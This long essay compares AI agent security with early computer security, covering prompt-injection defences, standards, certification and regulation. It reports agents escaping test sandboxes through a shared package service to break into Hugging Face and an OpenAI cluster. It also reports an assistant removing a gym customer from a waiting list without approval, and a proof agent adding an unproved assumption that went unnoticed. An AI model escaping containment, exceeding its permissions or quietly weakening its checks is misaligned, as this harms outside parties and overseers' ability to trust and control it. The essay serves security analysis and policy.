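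*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more serious case at OpenAI, which occurred during internal training and tests with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. Agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The network restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but not the requests that the package service made for them.

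### What would count as a secure agent?

A verifier also needs a precise statement of what the monitor should guarantee. The traditional guarantee is noninterference, which means that nothing an observer sees depends on secret data. Useful agents violate it on purpose, for example by telling people when their user is free to meet. Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy, which covers data the agent copies into a message but not what an observer can work out from the agent's choice of actions.

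*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the imaginary one would not also reveal. By this definition, an agent that shares its user's calendar with anyone who requests a meeting is secure even when an injection triggers the sharing, but not if an injection can make it also share a password reset code.

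The main theorem concerns a "fence", in which the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. With the fence, the agent is secure in this sense if each injection makes only one call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The result holds for an attacker who sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing. If the monitor waits until after the first untrusted email, an injection can act before the tools are withdrawn.

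The invoice example shows two limits of this approach. First, a fence that covered payments would stop the agent from paying anything after it read the email. This would still satisfy relative security, as would a monitor that refuses everything. Second, relative security covers only leaks of information, so an agent that paid account B would not violate it.

Dongol proved the theory with a proof assistant and used it to classify 25 small example agents as secure or insecure. Like the design proofs of the 1980s, the proof does not rule out programming mistakes in a real monitor.

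### Four difficulties, old and new

Christodorescu and colleagues identify four difficulties in applying the older methods to agents. Engineers in the 1970s were already familiar with some of them.

The trusted computing base of a reference monitor for AI agents may include a part that behaves unpredictably, such as a language model. If the monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. The nearest counterpart in the 1970s was hardware that failed at random. The Anderson panel assumed that hardware would work, but nobody can reasonably assume the same about a language model.

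The usual answer is to keep the model outside the trusted base as far as possible. Another is to check its decisions against reliable facts. For example, a system called SkillFence corrected a voice assistant's misunderstandings with the owner's browsing history and installed apps. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that nobody can build provable defences on an unpredictable base.

Security policies also change with every task. After paying the bill, the manager might ask the agent to tell Harbour Print that the money is on its way. The agent now needs permission to send mail, but it has already handled an untrusted email. Starting a new conversation would be safe but lose useful context. The military's fixed classification rules avoided this problem in the 1970s, but the access matrix did not. File owners could change its entries at any time, and no general procedure could always predict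 the effects.

Researchers now have models translate a user's request into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that someone must also verify the translation. Ideally, the request and the rules would agree on every possible decision, but an exact check is impossible when the request contains vague words like "sensitive". The paper suggests restricting the language of the rules, and possibly of the request, and finding a limit on how far the rules can diverge from the request.

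It can also be unclear where to put the check. If the agent pays through the bank's website, it acts by clicking on the screen, and a rule written in terms of clicks cannot single out account B. Kernel designers had a much clearer place for the check because the hardware checked every reference to memory. But they had a similar problem at a higher level, since SIGMA labelled whole messages while its users worked with paragraphs.

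CaMeL creates a new boundary by making the agent write a program. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. The account number appears in these requests as a named value, but ceLLMate needs information from the website's developers to interpret them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) applies similar checks to web requests and tool calls, but does not yet offer a way to check programs that communicate in other ways.

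The hardest of the four difficulties is that agents must sometimes follow instructions they find. Even an honest invoice contains an instruction to pay a particular account. People in the 1970s had the same problem with borrowed programs, which were useful but might contain a Trojan horse. The star property limited where such a program's output could go. This restriction works less well for the invoice, because the payment has to depend on something in the email.

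Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with the way web browsers run code from unfamiliar sites. Browsers track where each script came from and confine it, whereas agents often can't do either reliably. One proposal is endorsement, in which a person or a policy accepts a particular piece of untrusted data for one purpose. Signing documents could also help by proving who wrote them. But a signature from the supplier's email system would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker controlled the mailbox.

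### What shipped products use

Commercial products use parts of this approach, mostly around the agent rather than inside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining permission rules, a model that assesses proposed actions and an optional sandbox enforced by the operating system. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues found some form of sandbox in all five agents they compared, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A sandbox can limit the damage an agent does to the computer, but it doesn't separate the manager's request from the supplier's email inside the agent.

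Li and colleagues also compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. Only 11 had a true equivalent in agents, and 65 had none at all. Most of those 65 were protections. Rules written in an agent's instructions met none of the Anderson panel's three requirements. In experiments, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged line as a genuine user message when they resumed a saved conversation containing it.

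Agents that people install and extend themselves have similar gaps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw, a very popular open-source agent, and three related systems, two of them built with security in mind. All four put trusted and untrusted text in the same model context. They also ran their file access checks at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, so neither was protected from the other.

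These two studies cover agents that run on people's own computers, so they give less evidence about agents that companies host for business customers. Standards for connecting agents to outside services are spreading, but Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that these standards provide only broad permissions. For example, a standard can authorize an agent to use the payment service, but it can't distinguish between account A and account B.

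FIDES may have gone further toward deployment than most. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed form that treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. This default makes the system easier to adopt, but an unlabeled email would pass the integrity check.

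## Who sets and pays for agent security, compared with the Pentagon's role

Researchers have designed monitors that stop most prompt injections in tests, and products already use parts of them. Whether the other parts reach ordinary customers depends on who demands them and who pays. For time-sharing computers, the Pentagon supplied the security policy, much of the research money and eventually the evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book. No single organisation does all of this for AI agents. Governments mostly publish advice, AI companies fund much of the research, and the nearest thing to an Orange Book rating comes from a start-up that also insures the products it certifies.

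### What NIST asked and what companies answered

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now leads much of the American government's work on agent security. Stephen Walker had wanted to put the Pentagon's evaluation centre at this civilian agency in 1980. The public part of NIST's work on agents began with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which was open for comments from 8 January to 9 March. NIST asked about three kinds of risk: hostile input such as prompt injections, models with hidden backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong goal.

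NIST's motives were partly economic. It wrote that security problems could hold back the use of agents and so hurt American competitiveness, though it also mentioned dangers to infrastructure and public safety. One question was how someone could assess the security of a particular agent and what information would help, which is close to the purpose of the Orange Book.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a paper for the Technology Policy Institute think tank in Washington, summarises the more than 80 substantive comments received. The most common request, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was for NIST to extend its existing guidelines instead of writing a separate scheme for agents. Trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary.

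Many respondents also opposed relying on the model to refuse bad instructions. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one layer of predictable software outside the model to enforce the rules, which is the main idea behind a reference monitor. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and about once every 100 days at 99.999%.

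Some companies recommended the kind of product they sell. Okta, which sells identity services, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one firm could dictate the whole framework, because the respondents work on many different parts of an agent. But they warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses could become the default, which would give the firm behind it a lasting advantage.

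NIST's summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents thought the established principles of computer security still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

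### Standards still in preparation

When NIST (2026) published the request, it said the answers would inform "voluntary guidelines". On 17 February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, linked the initiative to competition with China in *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026).

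NIST's identity work has so far produced a concept paper and a series of blog posts. Fisher (2026) argued in August, in *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Identity matters because a service cannot apply access rules to an agent it does not recognise, but it solves only part of the problem. In the Harbour Print example, the bank could verify that the office manager's agent had sent the payment request and still not know that account B came from a doctored email.

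On 9 November NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), with comments due by 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so NIST was still settling the terms that someone might use to write requirements ten months after its request for information.

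The draft refers to "SI systems" because the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate. NIST's definition of an agent hardly changed.

### Advice from the cyber agencies and OWASP

Six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also recommended checking each request at a central point while the agent is running, much as a reference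 monitor would.

The agencies wrote that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. Ware's task force had taken a similar position on open systems in 1970. The Pentagon could act on that position by refusing to approve its own computers for classified work. The agencies' advice doesn't give them that power over private companies, and they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

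An advisory body can do little after an incident, as a case in Australia showed in August. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by referring the public to its guidance.

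OWASP, a community that publishes free advice on software security, had released its own list of ten agent risks in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links many of the entries to real incidents. The first entry covers hidden instructions that redirect an agent, as in the EchoLeak attack. Others cover poisoned memory, which was the problem in the ChatGPT app, and persuasive explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. Developers can use the list to check for risks they have overlooked, but it does not set a level of security that a product must reach.

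### A private certificate for agents

None of these documents rates products as the Orange Book did. The closest equivalent is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, describes it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (Zeltser). AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and reliability. An auditor reviews a vendor's evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter.

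Companies have started to use AIUC-1. The voice company ElevenLabs has a certificate for its agent platform, which runs more than three million agents, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Since June, vendors have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark in a public registry run by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026). BSI, the British standards company, now offers audits of the operational controls.

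| Document | Issuer and date | Force | Rates products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agent risks | OWASP, December 2025 | Voluntary | No |
| Guidance on adopting agents | Six cyber agencies, May 2026 | Voluntary | No |
| Posts on agent identity | NIST, August and October 2026 | None | No |
| Draft taxonomy of attacks | NIST, November 2026 | None; for use in later standards | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, 2025 | Voluntary, though buyers or insurers may ask for it | Certifies them |

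Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. It is independent of the builders only in the narrow sense that it does not build agents itself. The vendor chooses the auditor, the agent to submit and the tools to include, so a buyer might use the same product with an email connection that nobody tested. Rated computers had a similar problem when customers added network software that the evaluators had never examined.

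AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed, because their insurance would have to pay. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the policy covers. In a made-up example, AIUC earns $50,000 a year from a vendor whose agent has a 5% chance of causing a major loss. If the policy covers $5 million, the expected payout is $250,000 and AIUC should refuse the business. If it covers only $500,000, the expected payout is $25,000 and AIUC can profit from certifying the same unsafe agent.

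Frequent testing improves on the old system, which took 33 months to rate Multics, and it suits software that changes every few months. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. If an agent's security needs constant checking, a certificate for one version will not stay useful for long.

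### A fixed policy and a divided market

Computer manufacturers saw the government as only one customer among many, but the Pentagon had the advantage of existing classification rules, which gave evaluators a fixed policy to test products against.

Buyers of agents have no such shared policy. A bank may want a person to approve every new payee, while a software company may want its agent to run commands unattended overnight. Even within one office, each request needs its own rules. An evaluator can test whether an agent obeys a given policy, but cannot assume that the next customer will choose the same one.

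AIUC-1 lets vendors define much of what they submit, as the European ITSEC scheme did in the 1990s. That approach produced far more evaluations than the Orange Book did, and it could also increase the number of agent evaluations. But customers have to read each certificate closely, because two certified agents may have passed quite different tests.

### Public research money and company money

The Anderson panel's whole research plan would have cost about $30 million, less than IBM was planning to spend on computer security. But IBM's money was mainly for an existing product, while the Air Force was willing to pay for a new kind of operating system that had no customers yet.

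AI companies now pay for some of that riskier work. Google DeepMind developed CaMeL, Microsoft developed FIDES, and researchers from three leading AI companies helped break the twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. Private investors also fund certification. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million in seed funding, half the Anderson panel's budget in nominal dollars, though a dollar bought several times more in 1972.

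Spreading the work over several companies protects it from a decision like the Pentagon's in 1976, when one order stopped most of the Air Force's research. But companies drop unprofitable projects, as Digital did with its secure VAX. A company may also publish a research design but leave it out of its products if the design, like FIDES, completes fewer tasks. The Air Force could have accepted such a loss for the sake of secrecy, but a company selling to the public has to worry that customers will switch to a rival.

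### Secrecy and open publication

Agent security is far more open than military computer security was. The Ware Report stayed classified for more than nine years, while NIST said it would post all relevant comments on agent security unchanged. Researchers publish their attacks within months, often with the code, so a small company can learn from failures at a large one.

NIST asked which disclosures about agents might create new vulnerabilities if made public, the same question Saltzer faced when he restricted access to MIT's list of open holes in Multics. The question is harder for agents because a published attack may work on several companies' models, and no developer can simply fix a line of code before it spreads. Companies also control most of the evidence about their unreleased models, so outsiders usually learn about failures inside a laboratory only when the company reports them.

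### Agents that left their test environments

Such failures became public in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. In OpenAI's case, these included Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was an outside company with no part in the test, whereas the penetration testers of the 1970s had worked on computers whose owners were expecting an attack.

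On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires written safety arguments backed by evidence before a model moves from research to wider use.

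The pause shows that a company will sometimes accept a costly delay without a court or regulator ordering one. It also allowed much faster changes than the Pentagon managed. Ware's task force formed in 1967 and did not deliver its report until 1970. OpenAI had an easier job because it was changing its own systems and did not need to persuade a whole industry. It also decided for itself when the new arrangements were good enough to end the pause.

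The American government responded with more advice. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, limiting how agents communicate with one another, and preparing ways to shut agents down quickly. The agencies also ask companies to notify the government and anyone affected by an incident. Anyone may share the document freely, which would have been unusual for the NSA's early work on computer security.

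In an opinion piece on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), Parnes argued that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but the document does not require companies to follow it.

The practices also do little to settle how secure a product should be against prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. They classify an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is sensible for investigators, because an agent that escapes by itself needs a different response from one that an attacker has tricked. But it means the government's quickest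 response to the 2026 incidents mostly addressed a different problem from the prompt injections that attackers plant in emails to ordinary offices.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Pentagon's evaluation centre could only refuse to give a product the rating its maker wanted.

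The Commission soon began using its position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported (via Reuters) that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

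These cases will test whether the law applies where the incidents happened. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests inside a laboratory. If they are right, the Commission may have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over the training and testing beforehand. Even if they are wrong, a customer could not learn from an investigation of two companies which of ten email agents is the safest.

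### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions.

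OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information before publication and ask for a delay.

The Pentagon's evaluators had similar access in some ways, because manufacturers gave them source code and let them question engineers. But they checked every product against the same published list of requirements. The new assessors can look at problems that no list yet covers, which is useful in a fast-changing field, but their reports will be harder to compare across companies. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the assessors' authority, because bank examiners can legally demand records, while METR relies on an agreement with the company it is examining.

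### Liability, procurement and insurance

Voluntary guidance can become hard to avoid even without a new law. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care in negligence suits, and expect government buyers and insurers to copy it into their own requirements. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part in NIST's work early, before it influences purchasing and supervision.

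The Orange Book's ratings similarly became a gradual part of military purchasing, until the 1987 policy required C2. Procurement changed what companies submitted for evaluation, but it worked only for a fairly low class that customers mostly wanted already.

Liability could reach further because it also protects people who never bought the product. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had no contract with the agent's maker. If a court held the maker or the user responsible, that party would have a reason to prevent the next case. But courts do not yet have an agreed standard for what a careful company should do to secure its agents. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that even the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

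Insurance may pressure companies sooner, because an insurer can set conditions before anyone goes to court. In an interview with Fortune, Rune Kvist of AIUC compared certification to airbags, which get drivers better insurance rates. But car insurers know from millions of claims how much airbags help. Insurers have a much shorter record for agents, and the threat changes with each new model and attack.

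Prompt injection is also hard to insure because many customers may have losses at once. Car accidents are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can predict roughly how many customers will claim each year. But one good prompt injection attack can work on several companies' models, so customers of all of them could file claims in the same week. An insurer might respond by requiring better monitors, or by excluding such attacks from its policies, which would leave the victims with the loss.

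### Does commercial pressure help?

The first of two plausible readings of these events is that companies selling agents to millions of people feel pressure much sooner than the Pentagon's suppliers did, because their failures become news and their customers can leave. No penetration test in the 1970s had effects as quick as those of the 2026 incidents. Within a few months, OpenAI had changed how it trains its models, both companies had announced new access for outside assessors, and the Commission had begun asking questions.

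The second reading is that the market still rewards whoever ships first. Honeywell stopped paying for proofs of SCOMP because it expected them to attract few extra customers. Agent vendors face much the same choice. Customers notice immediately when a monitor makes an agent refuse a task, but they rarely see the attacks it prevents. Organisations are already using agents in critical infrastructure, while the six cyber agencies advise using agents only for low-risk work.

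The evidence from 2026 supports the first reading for containment and the second for product security. The quick responses followed dramatic failures in which an AI company was linked by name to a break-in at another company. Prompt injection has caused a steady series of smaller incidents, enough for OWASP to base a list on them, and governments have responded to those mainly with guidance.

A purchasing rule could change this, as the C2 policy did for access lists and activity logs. For example, an agency might refuse to buy any agent that can send money unless software outside the model checks the payee. But such a rule needs published criteria and someone to test products against them. NIST has not yet issued such criteria for agents, and the vendor decides which tools to include in the test for the only certificate with any market demand.

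## How long each stage took and what that implies for agents

Agents have had a design principle and a working prototype since at least March 2025, but no government has published criteria for rating them. Time-sharing computers got such criteria 16 years after Ware and Peters described the problem in public. The table counts the years for both technologies from when the problem was publicly described. Figures in brackets count from first use, which was 1961 for time-sharing and June 2020 for agents, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers.

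| Stage | Time-sharing computers | Years from 1967 (from 1961) | AI agents | Years from September 2022 (from June 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | Conference session, 1967 | 0 (6) | Willison names prompt injection, September 2022 | 0 (2.3) |
| Design principle | Reference monitor, 1972 | 5 (11) | Dual-model pattern, April 2023, or CaMeL, March 2025 | 0.6 (2.8) or 2.5 (4.8) |
| Working prototype | MITRE's kernel, by 1976 | 9 (15) | CaMeL, March 2025 | 2.5 (4.8) |
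| Evaluation criteria | Orange Book, 1983 | 16 (22) | None from a government; AIUC-1 from a private company, 2025 | Over 4 (over 6), or about 3 (about 5) with AIUC-1 |
| First evaluated product | First Orange Book ratings, 1984 | 17 (23) | None, unless AIUC-1 certificates count | Over 4 (over 6) without them |
| Routine use | Mandatory access control on Android phones, 2014 | 47 (53) | Not yet | Over 4 (over 6) |

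Lipner supplies several of the time-sharing dates, and timeline charts from the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) show the main events in the same order. Some entries are generous, since MITRE's kernel was only a demonstration and CaMeL has mostly done simulated tasks. A stricter reader could date the time-sharing prototype to SCOMP in the early 1980s.

First use is hard to date for agents because the GPT-3 programs of 2020 mostly produced text, and agents with tools became common only after September 2022. Researchers therefore described the problem before many people had much to lose from it, whereas people had been sharing computers for about six years by 1967. The number of years since the public statement is the better measure, and the number since first use serves as a check.

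### Scaling the old intervals

The simplest forecast is that agent security will follow the same course as time-sharing security, only faster. In time-sharing, the reference monitor came 5 years after 1967 and the criteria came 16 years after, or 3.2 times as long. CaMeL came 2.5 years after September 2022. If it is the equivalent of the reference monitor, criteria for agents should take 2.5 × 3.2 = 8 years and arrive in September 2030. The dual-model pattern came after seven months. If that is the equivalent, criteria should have arrived after about 22 months, in July 2024.

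Other reasonable starting points give other dates.

| Assumption | Criteria due if the dual-model pattern was the principle | Criteria due if CaMeL was |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions, from September 2022 | July 2024 | September 2030 |
| Same proportions, from the first paper on indirect injection in February 2023 | August 2023 | October 2029 |
| Same proportions, from first use | February 2026 | December 2029 |
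| Same 11-year gap between principle and criteria | 2034 | 2036 |

The forecasts run from 2023 to 2036, and three of the eight dates have already passed without government criteria. The dates in the CaMeL column look more believable mainly because they are still in the future. The dual-model pattern arguably passes the test for a design principle, since other builders could follow its rule that outside text must never reach the model that can use tools.

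The method fails because the early intervals measure different kinds of work. Anderson's panel had to turn a few scattered ideas into checkable requirements. CaMeL built on decades of research on tracking information through programs, and Willison's split between a privileged and an unprivileged part was an old idea in operating systems. The 2.5 years therefore measure how long it took to adapt known methods to a new kind of program.

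Agent security can borrow less from early computer security in the later stages. NIST could quickly copy the layout of the Orange Book, but officials and companies would still have to agree on what a secure agent must do, and a head start in research wouldn't speed that up. Someone would then have to build such agents and test them.

The 11 years between the reference monitor and the Orange Book divide into three periods. Research and the attempt to rebuild Multics took about four years. Another three years passed between the Pentagon's 1976 order to stop the Air Force's research and Nibaldi's first proposal for criteria in October 1979. Drafting took the remaining 46 months. The three-year gap had a lot to do with one department's decisions, which people working on agent security need not repeat, but they can't avoid some period of drafting.

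If NIST began drafting in January 2027 and took 46 months, it would finish in November 2030. The date is close to the first CaMeL forecast only by coincidence. NIST has not announced that it will write such criteria, and it could take less time than the Orange Book did, since that was the first document of its kind.

### Mandatory access control reaches ordinary users

Routine use took far longer than any other stage. The National Security Agency released SELinux, a version of Linux with mandatory access control, in December 2000, and Linux's developers added it to the standard kernel in 2003. Many administrators switched it off when it blocked programs they needed. Looking back in 2014, Lipner found little use of SELinux or its rival Trusted Solaris outside specialised national security work.

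That same year Google released Android 5.0, which enforced SELinux rules on every process on the phone. Mandatory access control had reached ordinary users 42 years after the Anderson panel's report.

Lipner was looking for customers who wanted classification labels, and there were few. Android instead uses mandatory rules to confine programs, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot easily reach the rest of the phone. Google and the phone makers write the rules. The phone's owner never assigns a label and probably doesn't know the rules exist.

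This approach can only partly work for agents. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, an Android app has a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose permissions from a list before anyone installs it. An agent's tasks come from its user, one request at a time. A company could still ship some rules that hold for every request, such as a ban on contacting unknown servers after reading a file of passwords, but it could not know in advance which supplier an office manager will want to pay.

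### The seL4 proof

The Anderson panel's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely also took decades to satisfy. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates the first formally verified general-purpose kernel, seL4, to 2009. A microkernel like seL4 keeps only the most basic functions of an operating system and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Its developers proved that the C code does what the specification requires, a step that SCOMP's developers had left out.

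*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that the kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and that its proof has roughly 200,000 lines. *ai could make formal verification economically viable* (2025) gives the effort as 20 person-years. At 220 working days a year, each person verified about two lines of C a day. Specialists before 1990 had managed two to six lines a day on a much simpler program. Better tools had let people finish a harder job, but proving each line took no less work.

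*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) notes that the verified kernel runs on only one processor core and that the proof leaves out devices that write directly to memory. The multi-core version was still unverified when *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* appeared, because researchers lacked good ways to reason about several processes running at once.

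### SQL injection and buffer overflows

One history can't show whether slow adoption is normal, but two other well-known security problems followed a similar course.

Jeff Forristal described SQL injection in *Phrack*, a hackers' magazine, in December 1998. The programming language Java had offered a complete and fairly simple fix since 1997, in the form of prepared statements, which keep commands and input apart. But each programmer had to remember to use them in every query, and in 2023 criminals still used SQL injection to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations through MOVEit, a file transfer product.

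A buffer overflow can happen when a program doesn't check the size or destination of its input and writes past the space set aside for it. An attacker can use this to insert their own instructions. Anderson's panel described such an attack on an operating system in 1972, and the Morris worm used one to spread across the internet in 1988.

A partial fix reached ordinary computers in 2004, when Microsoft updated Windows XP to use new processors that could mark areas of memory as data and refuse to run instructions stored there. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code already in memory. Languages that rule out most memory errors had existed for decades, but rewriting old software was expensive, and many of the languages were too slow for operating systems. Google eventually made these errors much less common in Android by writing new code in safer languages, including Rust.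 It reported in 2024 that their share of Android's vulnerabilities had fallen from 76% in 2019 to 24%.

In both cases, the date a remedy became known was a very poor guide to when people would use it. Progress came when a platform's owner applied a protection to everyone by default. That is easier to do for agents, because a handful of companies run many of them and can change a hosted product for all customers in a day. But agents have no equivalent of the prepared statement. Nothing yet makes the model reliably treat the doctored invoice as data, although a monitor can limit what the agent does with it.

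### AI-written proofs

The strongest reason to expect shorter intervals this time is that software proofs are getting easier to produce. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to prove a sample theorem from the seL4 project. Both models identified its source but misused one of the project's standard proof commands.

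Six months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT published a proof of the whole kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, fewer than seL4, but it runs on several processor cores and includes a file system. The proof applies to the compiled machine code on a detailed model of the processor, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus some computer rental. Claude Code agents wrote the proofs. The two researchers planned the work, designed the main abstractions, and sent 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words. If both worked every day, each accounted for about 33 lines of kernel code a day, roughly 16 times the rate for seL4. The comparison is loose because the two proofs cover different properties, but even a much smaller gain would have changed the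 prospects of Digital's secure VAX, whose team never finished its formal specification.

The proof development is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. People do not need to read most of it because a proof checker verifies it. They do need to understand the main theorem, which requires reading another 4,600 lines of definitions, not counting the processor model and other standard material.

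Keeping the proof up to date also took little effort. The researchers moved 26 times to a new version of xv6. Among the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the programmers had added a check to the kernel, which changed the specification too. Honeywell, by contrast, needed trained reviewers to audit every change to Multics' security software after 1985.

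Other results from the second half of 2026 point the same way:

- Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes how one researcher directed agents for five weeks to produce a chain of checked software and hardware, from an application down to a processor design.
- *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that one researcher and a team of agents took four weeks to build and verify a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code as it runs.
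- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.
- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

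The last of these covers many entry points but proves only limited properties of each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at those entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They don't show that the library returns correct answers.

### Deciding what to prove

The xv6 project also had problems that faster proving could not fix. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their agents good at filling in proofs but bad at choosing abstractions. The agents specified the file system in terms of individual disk blocks and got stuck until the researchers made them reason about files and directories. On another task, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not recognised.

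The most worrying mistake concerned recovery after a power failure. The theorem about recovery was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but neither researcher had read all of it. They learned of the problem late in the work, only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

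A proof checker could not have caught this, because the theorem was valid, though nothing useful about a real power failure followed from it. *Pre-QED* (2026) makes the general point that proofs are only as trustworthy as their specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in making this claim, but the xv6 project supports it, since changing existing specifications was the slowest kind of work in that project.

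The finished xv6 theorem also doesn't show that one process cannot leak data to another. The Pentagon cared most about this property, and an office with an agent that reads its mail would care about it too.

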